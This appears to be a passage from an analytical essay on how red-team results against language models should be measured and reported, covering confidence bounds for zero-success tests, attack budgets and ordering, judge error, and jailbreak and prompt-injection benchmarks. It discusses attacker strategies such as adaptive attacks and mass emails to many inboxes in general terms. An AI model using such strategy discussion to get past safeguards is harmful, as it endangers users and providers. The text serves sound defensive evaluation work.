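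Most of the other items also come from records that a tester can keep automatically. The tester can recalculate the rate under a smaller cap from a log that lists the goal, the attack, its position in the sequence and the verdict for every attempt. Such a log is not enough to calculate the spread across attack orders, because a test that stops at the first success never runs the later attacks on that goal. For that, the tester has to do extra runs or run the full library on a small sample of goals.

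### The rule of three

A result of 0% needs an upper bound. The rule of three, which Timm and colleagues used in their cost estimates, follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of n independent random draws has the same chance r of success. The chance that all n fail is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce a complete failure 5% of the time:

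(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

After 100 draws without a success, the approximate bound is 3% (the exact value is 2.95%). After ten, the exact bound is 26%, and the approximation gives 30%, which is slightly too cautious. A tester who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 draws without a success.

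If r equals the bound, an attacker who makes n draws of the same kind has a 95% chance of at least one success. A test of 1,000 attempts with no successes is therefore compatible with a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in another 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 independent draws has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need to bound r at about 0.005%, which takes roughly 58,000 attempts with no successes.

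The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of those users meet, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, or about one breakable scenario in 43. This is an impressive result, but it is far from showing that the problem is solved. In the later test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against either Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, and the same assumption gives a bound of 2.7% for each.

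Each of the 110 scenarios had ten attempts, so counting attempts instead of scenarios would make that bound look ten times lower, at 3/1,100, or 0.27%. But attempts in the same scenario are not independent draws. If 2.7% of all scenarios failed every time and the rest never did, a sample of 110 would still include none of the failing scenarios 5% of the time, however many attempts the tester made in each. Unless the tester has evidence that repeated attempts in a scenario are independent, n should be the number of scenarios.

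The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and an attacker who chooses attacks differently may succeed far more often. In FAR.AI tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Timm and colleagues, 1.8% of random combinations of jailbreak techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the combinations an expert chose. A test of only 100 random combinations would have had a 16% chance of finding none. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3%, which is correct for random combinations but much too low for expert ones.

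The rule also gives no bound from the 500 expert combinations that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the expert did not draw them at random from a larger set. Those failures are still useful evidence, but a reader has to judge how likely that expert was to find a weakness, known in search theory as the detection probability.

A judge that misses successes loosens the bound. If it recognises only a share s of real successes, ruling out the same rate takes 1/s times as many failures, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). With the 23.6% miss rate that Timm and colleagues measured, the bound is about 3.9/n.

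### One result written twice

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence about an invented model:

> In red-team testing, the model resisted 96% of attacks.

A full claim about the same test might read as follows:

> The target was the public version of the model with its standard filters. The simulated attacker had one ordinary account, which the provider had exempted from suspension, and a library of 60 public jailbreak techniques that took about 40 hours to collect. The tester drew 200 goals at random from a list of 2,000 and made up to 20 calls for each, each in a new conversation, stopping at the first success that a person confirmed. The tester tried the techniques in order of their success rate on the previous model, measured on other goals. The success rate was 4% at one call, 11% at five and 19% at 20 (95% interval: 14% to 25%). When the techniques were tried in five random orders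 instead, the rate at 20 calls was between 12% and 16%. People checked 1,500 randomly chosen responses that the automated judge had marked as failures and found no missed successes. No attack succeeded on the 40 goals about biological weapons, so the rate for such goals at 20 calls could be as high as 7%. The test did not include attacks that rewrite a prompt after a refusal.

The 96% is the share of goals on which the model resisted the first call. The developer could have reported other percentages from the same records. If the test took 3,480 calls and 38 of them succeeded, the model resisted 99% of calls. It resisted on 81% of goals when the attacker could use all 20 calls. All three figures are true, and the developer's short sentence would fit any of them.

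The longer version gives the provider a reason to limit repeated attempts. If its monitoring could reliably stop an account after five suspicious calls, an attacker with one account would reach 11% of the goals instead of 19%. The benefit would be smaller against attackers who open new accounts, and the provider could estimate this smaller benefit by reading the curve at a larger budget.

It also shows that the test is too small for some decisions. A company that will release the model only if attacks reach fewer than 1% of biological goals can't rely on a test where attacks failed on all 40. It needs about 300 goals with no successes, or some other kind of evidence. Someone who saw only the 96% might have assumed that the whole test applied to the most dangerous requests.

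Ordering attacks by how well they worked on the previous model did better than all five random orders. This suggests that some old weaknesses may have survived and that repairs could start there. The evidence is weak, because a useless ranking would still come first among six orders one time in six.

The judge check limits the possible error from missed successes. None were found in the 1,500 failures checked, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.2% of failures were really successes. That is about seven of the test's 3,442 failures, which could raise the number of reached goals from 38 to 45 and the rate from 19% to about 22%.

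A customer who expects skilled attackers would see from the claim's last sentence that the test does not cover them. The customer could then ask for a second test, or assume that the model will sometimes fail and so not give it access to sensitive data. Neither version supports a comparison with a rival model unless someone has tested the rival with the same goals, techniques and cap.

### Objections to fuller reporting

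Some testers may prefer one fixed, cheap protocol to a long list of disclosures. Running the same attacks in the same way on each new model shows whether the developer is making progress, even if the measured rate doesn't match any real attacker's. Timm and colleagues, for example, used the same pools of attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older model and none for the newer one, while the other four domains showed no such improvement. The fixed protocol revealed this difference, which a single headline score for each model would have hidden.

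A fixed test becomes less useful as developers learn to block its attacks. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that static, template-based attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each of the frontier models it tested. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks. Testing with only the static attacks would have made the models look almost perfectly robust and left very little room to measure further progress.

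Updating the protocol solves that problem, but the new results can no longer be compared directly with the old ones. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The later results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Gray Swan had begun testing with Anthropic's filters and fallback model switched on. A reader who compared the two figures might think that Opus 5 had become less safe.

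The best compromise is probably to keep the old test for a while and run both old and new models on the new one. Anthropic did this with its 400-call attacker. After removing two tasks and adding seven, it reran the test on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1. It also published results from both versions of the coding attacker. Without both sets of results, readers could not have seen that the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 depends on the attacker. Rerunning old models costs money, but a fixed protocol with occasional reruns is still much cheaper than a new full-scale study for every release.

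A more serious worry is that disclosure could help attackers, since a published attack order is in effect a list of what to try first. But most of the eight items, namely the cap, the unit, the success curve, the stopping rule and the judge's error rate, give an attacker no technique. A report can describe the search policy in general terms, such as "ordered by success on the previous model", and still give readers most of what they need. Timm and colleagues published the categories of techniques they used but shared the unredacted transcripts only with the affected providers. A tester could also give the exact order to an independent evaluator, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the test and the order itself once the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

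This doesn't remove all the risk. People can use results by domain to choose a model for a particular purpose, and Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users might compare models in this way. A developer with an unrepaired weakness therefore has a fair reason to delay the details, but much less reason to publish a favourable percentage in the meantime, because outsiders can't check it and may rely on it.

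Nobody knows how many attempts a real attacker will make, which is a good reason to publish a curve of attack success rate against number of attempts instead of the rate at a single budget. A bank whose monitoring blocks users after three suspicious requests can look at the rate for three attempts, and a government worried about a patient, well-funded group can look at the rate for the largest number of attempts. A customer who doesn't know the attacker's budget can still see how quickly the risk grows.

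Attackers may also spread their attempts over many victims, for example by sending the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If attacks succeed 0.07% of the time, as in the computer-use test, one attempt against each of a thousand users with a similar mix of tasks would produce 0.7 successful attacks on average. The success rate per attempt matters most to this attacker, while the rate after 200 attempts matters more to someone pursuing a single victim. It is hard to know which kind of attacker a product will attract, so developers should publish both rates, as Anthropic does for its Shade tests.

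No finite search can measure the worst case, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Security specialists might therefore object that all of this misses the point. The first coding attacker failed to break 13 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 5, and a reader could have believed those 13 were safe. The stronger attacker broke all 40 with the same number of attempts.

When developers decide whether to release a model, or customers choose between models, it helps to know that a particular kind of attacker reached 19% of goals in 20 calls, provided that nobody presents the other 81% as secure. Stating the budget and policy also makes the claim easier to refute, since another team can repeat the search and then try a better one. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, the assurance has to come from outside the test, such as ordinary software that refuses to transfer money until the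 user approves the payment.
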